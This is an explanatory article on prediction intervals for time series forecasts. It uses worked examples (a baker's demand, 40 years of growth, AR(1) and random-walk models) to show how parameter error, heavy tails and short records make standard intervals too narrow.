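# Prediction intervals for time series forecasts, and why point forecasts from short records mislead

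## What a prediction interval claims, and what a point forecast leaves out

A prediction interval is a range that a forecaster expects to contain a future value with a stated probability. A point forecast is a single number given as the prediction. *Demand Forecasting for Executives and Professionals* (Kolassa, Rostami-Tabar and Siemsen, 2023) describes a baker who must decide each morning how many bagels to make. The baker's point forecast for the day's demand is 500, and the 95% prediction interval runs from roughly 340 to 660.

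A time series forecast extends a set of observations ordered by date, such as daily sales or the yearly growth of an economy. T is the number of observations in the record, and the horizon, h, is the number of periods ahead the forecast reaches. A forecaster who has 40 annual figures and looks ten years ahead has T = 40 and h = 10.

An interval's nominal level is the forecaster's stated probability that the outcome will fall inside it. This is a claim about frequencies, so one miss refutes very little, but someone who issues a hundred 90% intervals is claiming that about ninety of the outcomes will fall inside them. The share that does is the coverage, and in published tests it is often below the nominal level. The stated probability also applies to each date separately. Chatfield (1998) warns in *Prediction Intervals* that with a separate 95% interval for each month of the coming year, the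 chance that at least one month will fall outside its interval is much more than 5%. If the misses were independent, that chance would be 46%.

People often confuse prediction intervals with confidence intervals. A confidence interval is a range for a fixed quantity that nobody observes directly, such as the true average of daily demand. A prediction interval is a range for a future value, which would vary from day to day even if the forecaster knew the average exactly. Suppose daily demand follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 500 and standard deviation 20. The 95% prediction interval for one day runs from about 461 to 539. If the 500 is an average over 100 past days, the 95% confidence interval for mean demand runs only from about 496 to 504, and a manager who used it to forecast daily sales would be wrong on roughly 85 days in 100. Collecting more data shrinks the confidence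 interval towards zero width, but the prediction interval remains wide enough to allow for the daily variation. Forecasters do not always keep the two terms separate. *Enhancing Macroeconomic Forecasts with Uncertainty-Informed Intervals* (Glocker and Kaniovski, 2025) uses "confidence intervals" for ranges around macroeconomic forecasts, a habit that Chatfield had already noted among econometricians.

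### Two models of a series

To compute an interval a forecaster usually starts from a model, a mathematical description of how each value arises from earlier values and from chance. Two simple ones are enough for most of the argument about short records. One is the first-order autoregression, or AR(1):

yₜ = μ + φ(yₜ₋₁ − μ) + εₜ

Here yₜ is the value in period t, μ is the long-run average, and εₜ is a new random shock each period, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. φ (phi) is the fraction of last period's gap from the average that carries over into this period. If the average is 2, φ is 0.5 and the latest value is 6, the point forecasts for the next three periods are 4, 3 and 2.5, because half of the remaining gap closes each period. The point forecast h periods ahead is the average plus φʰ times the latest gap.

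An AR(1) series is stationary if φ is between −1 and 1, meaning that it keeps returning to a fixed average and its spread stays stable. The size of φ determines the series' persistence, or how long the effect of a shock lasts. Five periods after a shock, 3% of the effect remains if φ = 0.5, and 77% if φ = 0.95.

When φ equals 1 the average μ cancels out of the equation, nothing pulls the series back, and the AR(1) turns into a random walk, a series whose shocks are permanent. Adding a constant step c, the drift, gives the random walk with drift:

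xₜ = c + xₜ₋₁ + εₜ

The point forecast is now the latest value plus h times c, which traces a straight line from that value. The level of such a series has no average to return to, but its period-to-period changes do, because each change is c plus a shock. A forecaster can therefore treat yearly growth rates as stationary while treating the level they add up to as a random walk.

### Where forecast errors come from

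Suppose the forecaster fits one of these models, issues a forecast and waits. R-bloggers' *Prediction intervals too narrow* (2014), a post by the statistician Rob Hyndman, gives four sources for the error that follows:

1. Future noise. The shocks between now and the forecast date have not happened yet, and a longer record does nothing to reveal them.
2. Estimated parameters. Nobody knows the true values of μ, φ, c and σ, so the forecaster estimates them from T observations and gets them somewhat wrong.
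3. The wrong model. The series may have needed a different equation, for instance a random walk where the forecaster fitted a stationary autoregression.
4. Structural change, a lasting shift in the process that generates the data. Chatfield's examples are the oil crisis of 1973 and the Gulf war of 1990, which abruptly altered many economic series.

freerangestats.info's *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (2016) divides the ground a little more finely, with a separate entry for choices such as how many past values the equation should include. It also locates the confidence interval on this map: a confidence interval usually measures the error in the estimated parameters and leaves everything else out.

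According to Hyndman, the usual software accounts for future noise and little else. It produces a plug-in interval, computed as if the fitted model and its estimated parameters were exactly true. Chatfield reckons that the effect of parameter error shrinks in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of observations, and is generally smaller than the effect of choosing the wrong model. With fewer than about 50 observations, however, parameter error can have an appreciable effect, especially for long horizons and models with many parameters. Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos (2020), in *Forecasting in social settings*, also say that neglecting model uncertainty is probably the main reason standard intervals are too narrow.

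A record gives better evidence about some of these errors than others. The scatter of past values is decent evidence about future noise, and we can use standard theory to estimate parameter error from it. Evidence about the form of the model is weaker, because several equations may fit the same few dozen points about equally well. The past values may hold no sign of a break that has not yet happened, and Chatfield thinks no method of computing forecasts or intervals is likely to succeed when one occurs.

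### Why the fit flatters the forecast

Residuals, the gaps between past values and the fitted model's values for them, tend to be smaller than future errors. This is partly because the forecaster chose the model's parameters to make the residuals small, and could not do the same for errors on future values.

Residuals understate forecast error on average, even in the simplest case. Suppose a series is a fixed average plus independent noise with variance σ², and the forecaster estimates the average from T values. The sample average is closer to the data, in squared distance, than the true average is, so the expected mean squared residual is σ²(1 − 1/T). The next value differs from the sample average because of its own noise and because the sample average is off, so the expected squared forecast error is σ²(1 + 1/T). With T = 40 the gap is only about 5%. But in a linear model with k coefficients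 the two factors become roughly 1 − k/T and 1 + k/T, so with ten coefficients and 40 observations the expected squared forecast error is about two thirds larger than the mean squared residual. Dividing the sum of squared residuals by T − k instead of T corrects the estimate of the noise variance, but it doesn't account for the forecast error caused by estimating the coefficients.

Choosing among models makes residuals understate forecast error even more. A forecaster who tries twenty equations and keeps the one with the smallest residuals has partly selected for a chance match to the noise. Ordinary residuals are also only one-step-ahead errors, and for nearly all models errors grow at longer horizons as shocks accumulate.

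Chatfield reports that when he and Julian Faraway fitted neural networks of various sizes to a well-known series of airline passenger numbers, the standard deviation of the one-step errors was typically about twice as large on data left out of the fitting as on the data used for it. The larger networks fitted better but forecast worse. This is a fairly extreme case because it involves one series and a flexible class of models, and the gap would be smaller for an AR(1) with three parameters. But errors on the fitting data generally understate forecast errors, and Makridakis and colleagues list the belief that the best-fitting model will forecast best among the faulty assumptions that held the field back.

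### One number out of a distribution

Prediction intervals and point forecasts both summarize a forecast distribution, the probabilities that the forecaster assigns to all possible future values. The ends of a prediction interval are two quantiles of this distribution. For example, an 80% interval can run from the 10% quantile, the value that the outcome has a 10% chance of falling below, to the 90% quantile. A point forecast is usually the distribution's mean or median, and the right choice depends on how serious different errors are.

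Suppose a baker makes bagels for 10 cents each, sells them for 1.50 dollars, and gives the leftovers away. Each unsold bagel loses 10 cents, and each bagel the baker is short loses 1.40 dollars of profit. Demand is normally distributed with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 80. Baking one more bagel gains 1.40 dollars if demand exceeds the current batch and loses 10 cents if it does not, so it pays to add bagels until the probability that the batch covers demand reaches 1.40 / (1.40 + 0.10), or about 93%. The 93% quantile of demand is 618 bagels. A baker who makes 618 loses about 16 dollars a day on average through shortages and leftovers, while one who makes 500 loses about 48. The point forecast of 500 was accurate for mean demand, but following it would have tripled the loss. The baker needs to know the spread of demand as well as the point forecast to arrive at 618.

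If the loss from a forecast error grows with the square of the error, the best single number to forecast is the mean of the forecast distribution. If the loss is proportional to the size of the error and equal in both directions, the best number is the median. If it is proportional but steeper on one side, as for the baker, the best number is a quantile, determined by the ratio of the losses per unit of error on the two sides.

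A good forecaster can look bad when the scoring measure doesn't match the feature of the distribution being forecast. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) compares three forecasters on 100,000 simulated daily values of a volatile asset. A "statistician" knew the process and always forecast the true mean for the day, an "optimist" always forecast 5, and a "pessimist" always forecast 0.05. The statistician had the lowest squared error, 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist. But the pessimist had a slightly lower absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, and the statistician's absolute percentage error was about 18 times the pessimist's. The asset's values were mostly small with occasional very large ones, so the median was less than half the mean and low forecasts scored well on the absolute measures. A forecaster with the statistician's knowledge who chose the best number for each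 measure beat all three on absolute error, with 0.86. Gneiting concludes that anyone requesting a point forecast should either announce the scoring measure in advance or name the feature of the distribution they want, such as the mean.

### Forty years of growth

An invented series of 40 annual growth rates, perhaps for a country's output, has an average of 2.0 log points and a standard deviation of 3.0. A log point is a change of 0.01 in the natural logarithm, close to 1% for small changes, and growth in log points can be added across years. If the rates are roughly normally distributed, output falls in about one year in four.

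Someone now asks how high the level will be in 40 years. The forecaster treats the logarithm of the level as a random walk with a drift of 2.0 log points a year, which gives expected growth of 80 log points over 40 years. Since e to the power 0.80 is 2.23, the point forecast is about 2.2 times the current level. The 40 growth rates in the record also add up to 80 log points, so the forecast assumes the level will grow by the same factor as it did over the past 40 years.

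The point forecast of 2.23 should be labelled as a median. The forecast distribution is symmetric for the logarithm but skewed for the level, with a longer upper tail, so the mean is a little higher, about 2.27 if future noise is the only source of error. Chatfield remarks that forecasters rarely correct the median to the mean, and that intervals need no such correction, because converting the two ends of an interval from logarithms back to levels leaves its probability unchanged.

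The larger uncertainties are in the drift, which is the average growth rate, and in the model. The central forecast is 1.8 times if the true drift is 1.5 percent a year, and 2.7 times if it is 2.5 percent. A planner has to use 40 noisy years of data to tell such rates apart, and to judge whether growth in one year carries over into the next and whether a single average held throughout. Even if it did, it may not hold for another 40 years. From the forecast of 2.2 times alone, a planner cannot work out whether a rise of only 1.5 times would be a surprise.

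## Computing an interval from a fitted model

The usual way to compute a prediction interval is to start from the point forecast and go an equal distance up and down:

point forecast ± z × σₕ

Here σₕ is the standard deviation of the forecast error h periods ahead, and z is the normal quantile for the chosen nominal level: 0.67 for a 50% interval, 1.28 for 80%, 1.64 for 90% and 1.96 for 95%. According to Chatfield, most intervals in practice come from this formula. It assumes that the forecast is unbiased and that the errors are roughly normal. If σₕ is calculated from estimated parameters, the result is a plug-in interval. *Empirical Prediction Intervals Revisited* (Lee and Scholtes, 2013) points out that such an interval has the right coverage only if the model is correct and the estimates are exact.

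The quantile comes from a table. Most of the work is in finding σₕ, which depends on how the model carries a shock forward.

### How the error grows in three models

In a random walk with drift, the value h periods from now is the latest value, plus h times the drift, plus h new shocks. The point forecast leaves out the shocks, so the forecast error is their sum. The variances of independent shocks add up, so if each shock has variance σ², the error has variance hσ² and standard deviation σ√h. In a Dow-Jones example from Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's forecasting textbook, the last value of the index is 3830 and the day-to-day changes have a standard deviation of 22, so the 95% interval for the next day runs from 3787 to 3873. The interval for ten days ahead runs from 3694 to 3966, which is √10, or about 3.2, times as wide.

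In a first-order autoregression each shock fades. By the forecast date, the shock that arrives one period earlier has shrunk to φ times its size, the one before that to φ², and so on:

error = εₜ₊ₕ + φεₜ₊ₕ₋₁ + φ²εₜ₊ₕ₋₂ + … + φʰ⁻¹εₜ₊₁

The variance is therefore σ²(1 + φ² + φ⁴ + … + φ²⁽ʰ⁻¹⁾), which sums to σ²(1 − φ²ʰ)/(1 − φ²). As h grows, this levels off at σ²/(1 − φ²), the variance of the series itself. For the earlier series, with an average of 2, φ = 0.5, a latest value of 6 and σ = 1, the forecasts for the next three periods are 4, 3 and 2.5. Their 95% intervals are 2.0 to 6.0, 0.8 to 5.2 and 0.3 to 4.7. The third is only slightly wider than the second, and later ones barely widen.

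The same reasoning covers ARIMA models, which are built from past values, past shocks and differences between successive values. The forecaster rewrites the model so that each value is a weighted sum of the current shock and earlier ones. The variance of the h-step forecast error is then σ² times the sum of the first h squared weights.

In simple exponential smoothing, each new forecast is a weighted average of the latest observation, with weight a, and the previous forecast, with weight 1 − a. Equivalently, it is the previous forecast plus a times the latest error. The forecast is the same for every horizon, because there are no new errors to change it until new data arrive.

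To find its error h periods ahead, suppose the forecaster went on updating. Over the next h − 1 periods the forecast would move by a times the sum of the h − 1 one-step errors, and the outcome would then differ from the updated forecast by one more one-step error. The gap between the outcome and the original forecast is the sum of these pieces. If the one-step errors are uncorrelated and have standard deviation s, the variance is

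[1 + (h − 1)a²]s²

The final error counts in full, and each earlier error counts only as much as it would have moved the forecast. Chatfield considers this formula reasonable even without a formally identified model for the series, provided that the one-step errors show no obvious correlation and the data have no trend or other feature the method ignores.

He and Yar applied the same approach to the Holt-Winters method, which extends exponential smoothing to series with trends and seasons. In the version where seasonal effects multiply the level, the interval tends to be wider near a seasonal peak and can narrow afterwards, so it does not always widen with the horizon.

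### The shortcut that multiplies by h

Some writers have proposed multiplying the variance of the one-step errors by h as a general approximation when no formula is available. Chatfield advises against ever using it, since it holds only for a random walk. The table gives the correct σₕ as a multiple of the one-step standard deviation.

| Model | h = 1 | h = 2 | h = 10 | h = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
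| Random walk (and the shortcut) | 1 | 1.41 | 3.16 | 6.32 |
| AR(1), φ = 0.95 | 1 | 1.38 | 2.57 | 3.18 |
| AR(1), φ = 0.5 | 1 | 1.12 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| Exponential smoothing, a = 0.3 | 1 | 1.04 | 1.35 | 2.12 |

Suppose the baker from earlier uses exponential smoothing with a = 0.3, the current forecast is 500 bagels, and the one-day errors have a standard deviation of 80. The correct 95% interval for the tenth day ahead is 500 ± 211. The shortcut gives 500 ± 496, or 4 to 996 bagels, which is too wide to be useful. This happens because the shortcut treats every shock as permanent, whereas exponential smoothing with a = 0.3 treats 70% of each shock as temporary.

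The shortcut can also make intervals too narrow. If growth rates follow an AR(1) with φ = 0.5, good years tend to follow good years, and a shock to growth eventually moves the level by about twice the shock's size. Ten years ahead, the correct multiplier for the level is 5.8, while the shortcut gives 3.16.

### Forty years of growth with known parameters

The forecaster with 40 annual growth rates can now put a range around the point forecast of 2.2 times the current level. If the average of 2.0 log points and the standard deviation of 3.0 are the true values, and growth is independent from year to year, the logarithm of the level is a random walk with drift. The forecast error after 40 years has a standard deviation of 3.0 × √40, or 19.0 log points, so the 95% interval for total growth is 80 ± 37.2, or 42.8 to 117.2 log points. This is 1.07 to 2.93 log points a year. The interval for the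 level runs from e^0.428 = 1.5 to e^1.172 = 3.2 times today's level.

| Years ahead | Average growth a year, 95% interval | Level as a multiple of today's: point forecast | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.9 to 7.9 | 1.02 | 0.96 to 1.08 |
| 10 | 0.1 to 3.9 | 1.22 | 1.01 to 1.47 |
| 40 | 1.07 to 2.93 | 2.23 | 1.5 to 3.2 |

The probability of a rise of 1.5 times or less is therefore about 2%. But this assumes that the parameters are known. Under that assumption, the interval for average growth narrows toward exactly 2.0 as the horizon lengthens, because good and bad years cancel out. In practice, 40 noisy years are not enough data to estimate the true average that precisely.

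### Simulating the future

A forecaster can also find an interval without any variance formula, by using the model to generate many possible futures:

1. Compute the point forecast for the next period.
2. Draw a random shock from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ and add it to the forecast. The sum is a simulated next value.
3. Treat the simulated value as if it were a real observation, compute the forecast for the following period and add a new shock. Continue up to the horizon.
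4. Repeat the whole process several thousand times.
5. For each future date, sort the simulated values. The 95% interval runs from the value with 2.5% of them below it to the value with 2.5% above it.

In the AR(1) example with a latest value of 6, the first forecast is 4. If the first shock is 0.8, the simulated value is 4.8, and the next forecast is 2 + 0.5 × 2.8 = 3.4. If the second shock is −1.1, the second simulated value is 2.3, and the third forecast is 2.15.

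For the three models above, simulation reproduces the formulas. Simulation is more useful for nonlinear models, which often have no convenient formula for errors more than one step ahead. Chatfield notes that the forecast distribution of such a model may even have two peaks, in which case a sensible forecast region could be two separate ranges.

Resampling changes only the second step. The forecaster draws each shock at random, with replacement, from the model's past residuals, and no longer needs to assume that shocks are normal. If large falls were more common than large rises in the past, they will also be more common in the simulated futures. When Hyndman and Athanasopoulos do this for the Dow-Jones example, the 95% interval for the next day moves from 3787–3873 to 3781–3871, and the one for ten days ahead moves from 3694–3966 to 3687–3961. Both shift down a little, which suggests slightly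 heavier losses than gains, but the normal distribution was a good approximation for this series.

The forecaster draws residuals rather than observations because shuffling the observations would destroy the dependence the model is meant to describe. For this to work, the residuals must be close to uncorrelated over time. When two series move together, the draws must preserve that relationship. *Bootstrapped prediction interval estimation*, published in Victoria's Economic Bulletin by the treasury of the Australian state of Victoria, does this by drawing the residuals of both series from the same past period.

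Resampling has weaknesses that a short record makes worse. A resampled shock can never be larger than the largest residual on record, and 40 independent years have a 67% chance of containing no one-in-a-hundred-year shock. The method also depends on the fitted model, since the residuals are whatever the model left unexplained. Chatfield cites a study by Meade and Islam in which resampling gave "far too narrow" intervals for growth curves, which level off towards a ceiling. The result is also still a plug-in interval unless the forecaster re-estimates the parameters on each simulated record.

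### Skewed and heavy-tailed errors

A symmetric interval with a normal quantile can go wrong because the errors are skewed, with a longer tail on one side, or heavy-tailed, with more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce. A longer record doesn't fix either problem, because forecast errors, unlike averages, need not become normal in large samples. *Bootstrap Joint Prediction Regions* (Wolf and Wunderli, 2012) shows why with an AR(1) model. As the record grows, the error in the estimated parameters vanishes, but the next shock remains, and its distribution can have any shape.

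In a random walk, the forecast error after 40 years is the sum of 40 annual shocks, and sums of many independent shocks are close to normal even if the individual shocks are not. The shape of the shocks' distribution therefore matters much more to the interval for next year's output than to the interval for output in 40 years. In an AR(1) with a small φ, the most recent shocks dominate the error at every horizon, so a longer horizon does little to make the error normal.

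The effect of heavy tails on coverage depends on the nominal level. Suppose the errors follow a t distribution with four degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails than the normal, and the forecaster knows their standard deviation exactly. A nominal 50% interval based on the normal distribution then contains about 61% of outcomes, and a nominal 80% interval about 86%. These intervals are too wide because extreme values inflate the standard deviation. At 95% the coverage happens to be almost exactly right. A nominal 99% interval contains only about 98% of outcomes, so it misses more than twice as often as it should.

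Chatfield suggests replacing z with a quantile from a heavier-tailed distribution or from the residuals. He also warns that an outlier close to the forecast date can disproportionately affect both the point forecast and the interval. A random walk forecast, for instance, starts from the latest value even if that value is an outlier.

The most common remedy for skewed errors is to model the logarithm of the series. Chatfield reports that skewness is especially common in annual economic series that cannot fall below zero and that grow steadily. Shocks to such a series tend to be proportional to its level, so taking logarithms makes their size stable. Logarithms also keep the forecast and both ends of the interval above zero. Hyndman and Athanasopoulos note in their textbook chapter *Transformations and adjustments* that a transformation may change the point forecasts little but the intervals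 a lot.

The endpoints of an interval can be converted directly from logarithms back to levels because the conversion keeps values in the same order. The level in 40 years is below 3.2 times today's exactly when total growth is below 117.2 log points, so the two events have the same probability. The median can also be converted directly, since half the futures remain on each side of it.

Converting a forecast from logarithms back to levels doesn't preserve the mean, because the mean depends on distances, and conversion stretches the distances above the median more than those below. In the growth example, a total one standard deviation above the forecast gives a level of 2.69 times today's, and one standard deviation below gives 1.84, so the mean is 2.27 while the median is 2.23. The usual correction is to multiply the converted forecast by 1 + σₕ²/2, with σₕ in natural logarithms, which gives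 a factor of 1.018 here.

The software package that Hyndman and Athanasopoulos use does not make this correction by default. Someone adding up sales forecasts for several regions has to turn it on, because medians, unlike means, generally do not add up across regions.

### One date or the whole path

Each interval so far refers to a single future date. A planner may instead want a band that will contain the whole path up to the horizon, for example to judge whether debts will stay affordable in every year. Chatfield's warning about a year of separate monthly intervals applies here, but how far such intervals fall short depends on how many misses the planner can accept. For six 95% intervals with independent misses, Jordà, Knüppel and Marcellino (2012), in *Empirical Simultaneous Prediction Regions for Path-Forecasts*, give a 73.5% chance that all six contain their outcomes and a 96.7% chance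 that at least five do.

In most forecasts, the errors at successive dates are related. In a random walk, a bad shock in the second year is still part of the error in the tenth, so values outside their intervals tend to come in clusters, and the chance of at least one is lower than if the errors were independent. The same calculation applies in medical research when an investigator repeatedly tests accumulating data, because both cases involve a running sum of random values. *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* gives the chance that such a sum breaches its 5% limits at least once as 19% over 10 steps, 25% over 20 and 32% over 50. For 10 independent intervals, the chance would be 40%. The 40-year growth forecast therefore has between a 25% and 32% chance of leaving its one-date 95% limits in at least one year, even with a perfect model.

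A band for the whole path needs a larger multiplier than 1.96. Wolf and Wunderli calculate 2.24 for two independent dates. For a random walk, the multiplier is 2.18 over two steps and 2.29 over three, according to *Sequential Analysis*, an online textbook chapter, and 2.56 over ten, according to *Sequential methods and trial protocols*. In the growth example, a multiplier of 2.56 gives a year-ten range of 0.96 to 1.56 times today's level, compared with 1.01 to 1.47 for the one-date interval. The Bonferroni correction, a cruder method, divides the permitted 5% of misses equally among the dates. With ten dates, each interval gets a 99.5% level and a multiplier of 2.81, which makes the band safe but wider than a random walk requires.

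Simulated paths give a multiplier for models that have no such table. In outline, Wolf and Wunderli's procedure divides each simulated path's error at every date by the standard deviation for that date, then records the path's largest result in absolute value. The multiplier for a 95% band is the 95th percentile of these recorded values. They recommend at least 1,000 simulations and re-estimate the model in each one. A forecaster who can tolerate a few misses may record the third-largest value instead, which gives a narrower band that allows two misses in, say, 24 months.

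A forecaster has to choose between these aims, since the same band cannot meet both. The ten-year band above contains the outcome for any particular year with a probability of 98.9%, which is more coverage than a planner interested only in year ten needs. Published charts usually show one-date intervals. Wolf and Wunderli criticized the Bank of England and Norway's central bank for using them in fan charts, which show growth and inflation forecasts as widening shaded ranges. Forecasting software can have the same limitation. According to Nixtla's documentation, its shaded 80% and 90% bands ignore the correlation between steps, and users should turn to simulated paths for questions such as the probability that total sales over several weeks exceed a threshold.

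### Which level to state

The 95% level is a convention, and some forecasters think it is a poor one. Granger (1996), in *Can We Improve the Perceived Quality of Economic Forecasts?*, proposed 50% intervals instead. At the time, according to Clements (2017) in *Sir Clive W.J. Granger's Contributions to Forecasting*, economic forecasts usually appeared with no indication of uncertainty. Chatfield explains that the calibration of 50% intervals is more robust to outliers and to failures of the model's assumptions.

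For the growth example the choice looks like this:

| Nominal level | Level after 40 years, as a multiple of today's | Residuals expected beyond each limit, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 to 2.5 | 10 |
| 80% | 1.7 to 2.8 | 4 |
| 90% | 1.6 to 3.0 | 2 |
| 95% | 1.5 to 3.2 | 1 |

The last column shows why the tails are hard to estimate. When the limits of a one-year 95% interval are read from 40 residuals, each limit depends on about one extreme value, and one unusual year more or less would move that limit a long way. Each limit of a 50% interval has ten residuals beyond it and is much more stable. Using a normal quantile avoids this instability only by assuming the shape of the tails, which is hard to check with so few residuals.

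Granger's remedy works best with limits taken from the middle of the observed errors. It works less well with the usual formula because outliers inflate the standard deviation. In the heavy-tailed example above, the 50% interval's coverage was furthest from its nominal level.

Widening the 95% interval to be safe is also unattractive. One proposal replaces 1.96 with 4.47, based on Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a known standard deviation. In the growth example, the interval would then run from a 5% fall in output to a fivefold rise. Chatfield calls such intervals embarrassingly wide and of little practical use, except to show how uncertain the future is.

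Chatfield objects to Granger's 50% interval because it is as likely to miss as to hit. As a compromise, he suggests using the standard formula at 90%, or perhaps 80%. This seems the better choice for a planner, who would know to expect one outcome in five to fall outside an 80% interval of 1.7 to 2.8. An 80% interval also depends less on the extreme tails than a 95% interval does. Chatfield also wants forecasters to state next to the interval that it assumes a correctly identified model, normal errors and a future that resembles the past.

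## Allowing for error in the estimated parameters

The plug-in interval for the growth example, 1.5 to 3.2 times today's level after 40 years, treats the average growth rate of 2.0 log points a year as exactly true. But the forecaster estimated that rate from 40 years of data. Annual growth has a standard deviation of 3.0 log points, so the average of 40 independent years has a standard error of 3.0/√40, or 0.47, and a true rate of 1.5 or 2.5 would fit the record well. An error of 0.5 is small next to one year's noise, but over 40 years it adds up to 20 log points, slightly more than the 19.0 standard deviation of the accumulated noise.

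### A random walk with an estimated drift

In a random walk with drift, the usual estimate of the drift c is the average of the T past changes. Its error is the average of T past shocks, which has variance σ²/T. Since the point forecast adds the estimated drift h times, the forecast error has two parts:

forecast error = h × (true drift − estimated drift) + sum of the next h shocks

Past shocks cause the error in the drift, and they are independent of future shocks, so the variances of the two parts add up:

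variance = h²σ²/T + hσ² = hσ²(1 + h/T)

Clements and Hendry (2000) give this derivation in *Forecasting with Difference-stationary and Trend-stationary Models*. The forecast variance grows in proportion to the horizon when the drift is known, but eventually grows with the square of the horizon when the drift is estimated from a record of fixed length. Sampson (1991) had already pointed out the quadratic growth in *The Effect of Parameter Uncertainty on Forecast Variances and Confidence Intervals*.

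The ratio h/T determines how much the drift error matters. One year ahead with T = 40, the drift error adds 2.5% to the variance and about 1% to the interval's width. When h = T, it contributes as much variance as the noise does, and the interval is about 1.41 times as wide as it would be if the drift were known. At h = 2T, it accounts for two thirds of the variance.

The forecaster also has to estimate σ from the T changes. If the shocks are normal, the forecast error divided by its estimated standard deviation follows a t distribution with T − 1 degrees of freedom. With 40 changes, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.02 instead of 1.96. Chatfield says that using the t distribution instead of the normal makes little difference unless the series has fewer than about 20 observations. With five changes, the multiplier is 2.78.

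In the growth example, the standard deviation of the 40-year error is 3.0 × √(40 × 2), or 26.8 log points. The 95% interval for total growth is 80 ± 54.3 log points, or 0.64 to 3.36 log points a year, which puts the level in 40 years between 1.3 and 3.8 times today's. Allowing for error in the estimated parameters raises the chance that the level will be at most 1.5 times today's from about 2% to about 7.5%.

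| Years ahead | Level, plug-in 95% interval | Level, with estimated drift and σ | Actual coverage of the plug-in interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 to 1.08 | 0.96 to 1.08 | 94% |
| 10 | 1.01 to 1.47 | 0.99 to 1.51 | 91% |
| 40 | 1.5 to 3.2 | 1.3 to 3.8 | 83% |
| 80 | 2.9 to 8.4 | 1.9 to 12.7 | 74% |

The last column assumes that the random walk is the right model, so it shows the effect of parameter error alone. As the horizon grows, the interval for average annual growth shrinks toward the confidence interval for the drift, 1.04 to 2.96, instead of to exactly 2.0, and it never gets narrower than that.

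More frequent data improve the estimate of σ but not the estimate of the drift. The estimated drift is the average change, which equals the last value minus the first, divided by T, so it depends only on the two ends of the record. Replacing the 40 annual figures with 480 monthly ones would give the same growth rate per year and the same drift error, because the horizon would also become 480 months. Only a record spanning more years would improve the drift estimate.

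Software differs on whether to include this error. According to R-bloggers, the Arima and rwf functions in R's forecast package can both fit a random walk with drift, but only rwf includes the uncertainty in the drift.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested the formula on the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer. They modeled the logarithm of each cost as a random walk with drift, estimated the drift from only five annual changes, and made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years from past dates. At 20 years, the formula attributes 80% of the error variance to error in the estimated drift. The squared errors grew with the horizon as predicted and shrank as expected when the records were longer, but they were about twice as large as the formula implies for independent shocks. Farmer and Lafond accounted for the difference by letting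 successive changes be positively correlated. They chose a correlation parameter of 0.63 to match the errors, but the individual series averaged about 0.25, so the higher value may also be compensating for other faults in the model.

They then used 33 annual changes to forecast the price of solar modules, which had been falling by about 10% a year. They estimated about a 5% chance that the price would be higher in 2030 than in 2013. If they had treated the drift as known, they would have estimated about 2%.

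Parameter error also matters for a series that fluctuates around a fixed straight line. If the forecaster knows the line, the error variance is σ² at every horizon. If the forecaster has to estimate it, Clements and Hendry approximate the variance as σ²(1 + 4/T + 12h/T² + 12h²/T³), which is 1.7σ² when both T and h are 40. Here too the variance eventually grows with the square of the horizon.

### Why short records understate persistence

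For a series that returns to an average, the most troublesome parameter is φ, which determines its persistence. Forecasters usually estimate φ by least squares, regressing each value on the one before. In short records this estimate is too low on average, by about (1 + 3φ)/T. If the true φ is 0.9 and T = 40, the estimate averages about 0.81.

Part of the bias, about (1 + φ)/T, comes from estimating the average. A persistent series can spend most of a short record on one side of its true average. The sample average then lies close to the data, so the series crosses it more often than it crosses the true average and seems to return to its average faster than it does.

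The remaining 2φ/T would be there even if the forecaster knew the average. The estimate of φ is too high in records where the shocks happen to push the series away from its average, and too low in records where they push it back. These errors do not cancel, because the error in the estimate is a sum of shocks times gaps from the average, divided by the sum of the squared gaps. Shocks that push the series away make the gaps and the divisor larger, which shrinks the overestimate. Shocks that push it back keep the gaps small, which enlarges the underestimate.

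If the estimate of φ is too low, shocks seem to fade too soon, which narrows the interval at long horizons. The standard deviation of the forecast error levels off at σ/√(1 − φ²) as the horizon grows. If the true φ is 0.9 and the estimate is 0.81, this limit is 2.3σ, but the plug-in interval uses 1.7σ. The interval is then about a quarter too narrow at long horizons, and a nominal 95% interval covers about 85% of outcomes.

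The interval is also centred in the wrong place, because the forecast returns to an estimated average rather than the true one. When φ = 0.9, successive values are so alike that the average of 40 of them has a standard error of about 1.4σ, more than the average of three independent values would have. Including this error brings the coverage to just under 80%.

*Prediction Intervals with ARIMA Processes* (Smith and Jarvis, 2015) describes the same problem for actuaries, who use such models to judge the risk of investment strategies. If past data have moved within a narrow range, the fitted model may return quickly to the middle of that range. But the data could have come nearly as plausibly from a process that returns slowly to a value far outside it. Intervals that allow for both possibilities can be far wider.

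### Analytic corrections

One remedy is to add the variance due to parameter error to the variance due to noise:

1. Compute the noise variance σₕ² from the fitted model, as for a plug-in interval.
2. For each parameter, work out how much the point forecast would change if the parameter changed by a small amount. Call this the slope.
3. Square each slope and multiply it by the variance of the parameter's estimate. If the errors in two estimates are correlated, include a term for their covariance.
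4. Add the results to σₕ², take the square root and multiply by a t quantile.

For the random walk, the slope of the forecast with respect to the drift is h and the variance of the estimated drift is σ²/T, so the recipe again gives a forecast error variance of hσ²(1 + h/T). For an AR(1), the point forecast is the series average plus φʰ times the gap between the latest value and that average, so its slope with respect to φ is hφʰ⁻¹ times the gap. The error from estimating φ is therefore largest when the latest value is far from the average.

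In the earlier AR(1) example, the average is 2, φ = 0.5, σ = 1 and the latest value is 6. Suppose the forecaster estimated the model from 40 observations. Two periods ahead, the noise variance is 1.25. Error in φ adds about 0.30 to this and error in the average adds about 0.06, and together they make the interval 13% wider. If the latest value had been 2, only the error in the average would have mattered, and the interval would have been about 2% wider.

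One period ahead, ordinary regression theory provides a ready-made version of this correction. The half-width of the interval is

t × s × √(1 + 1/T + g²/G)

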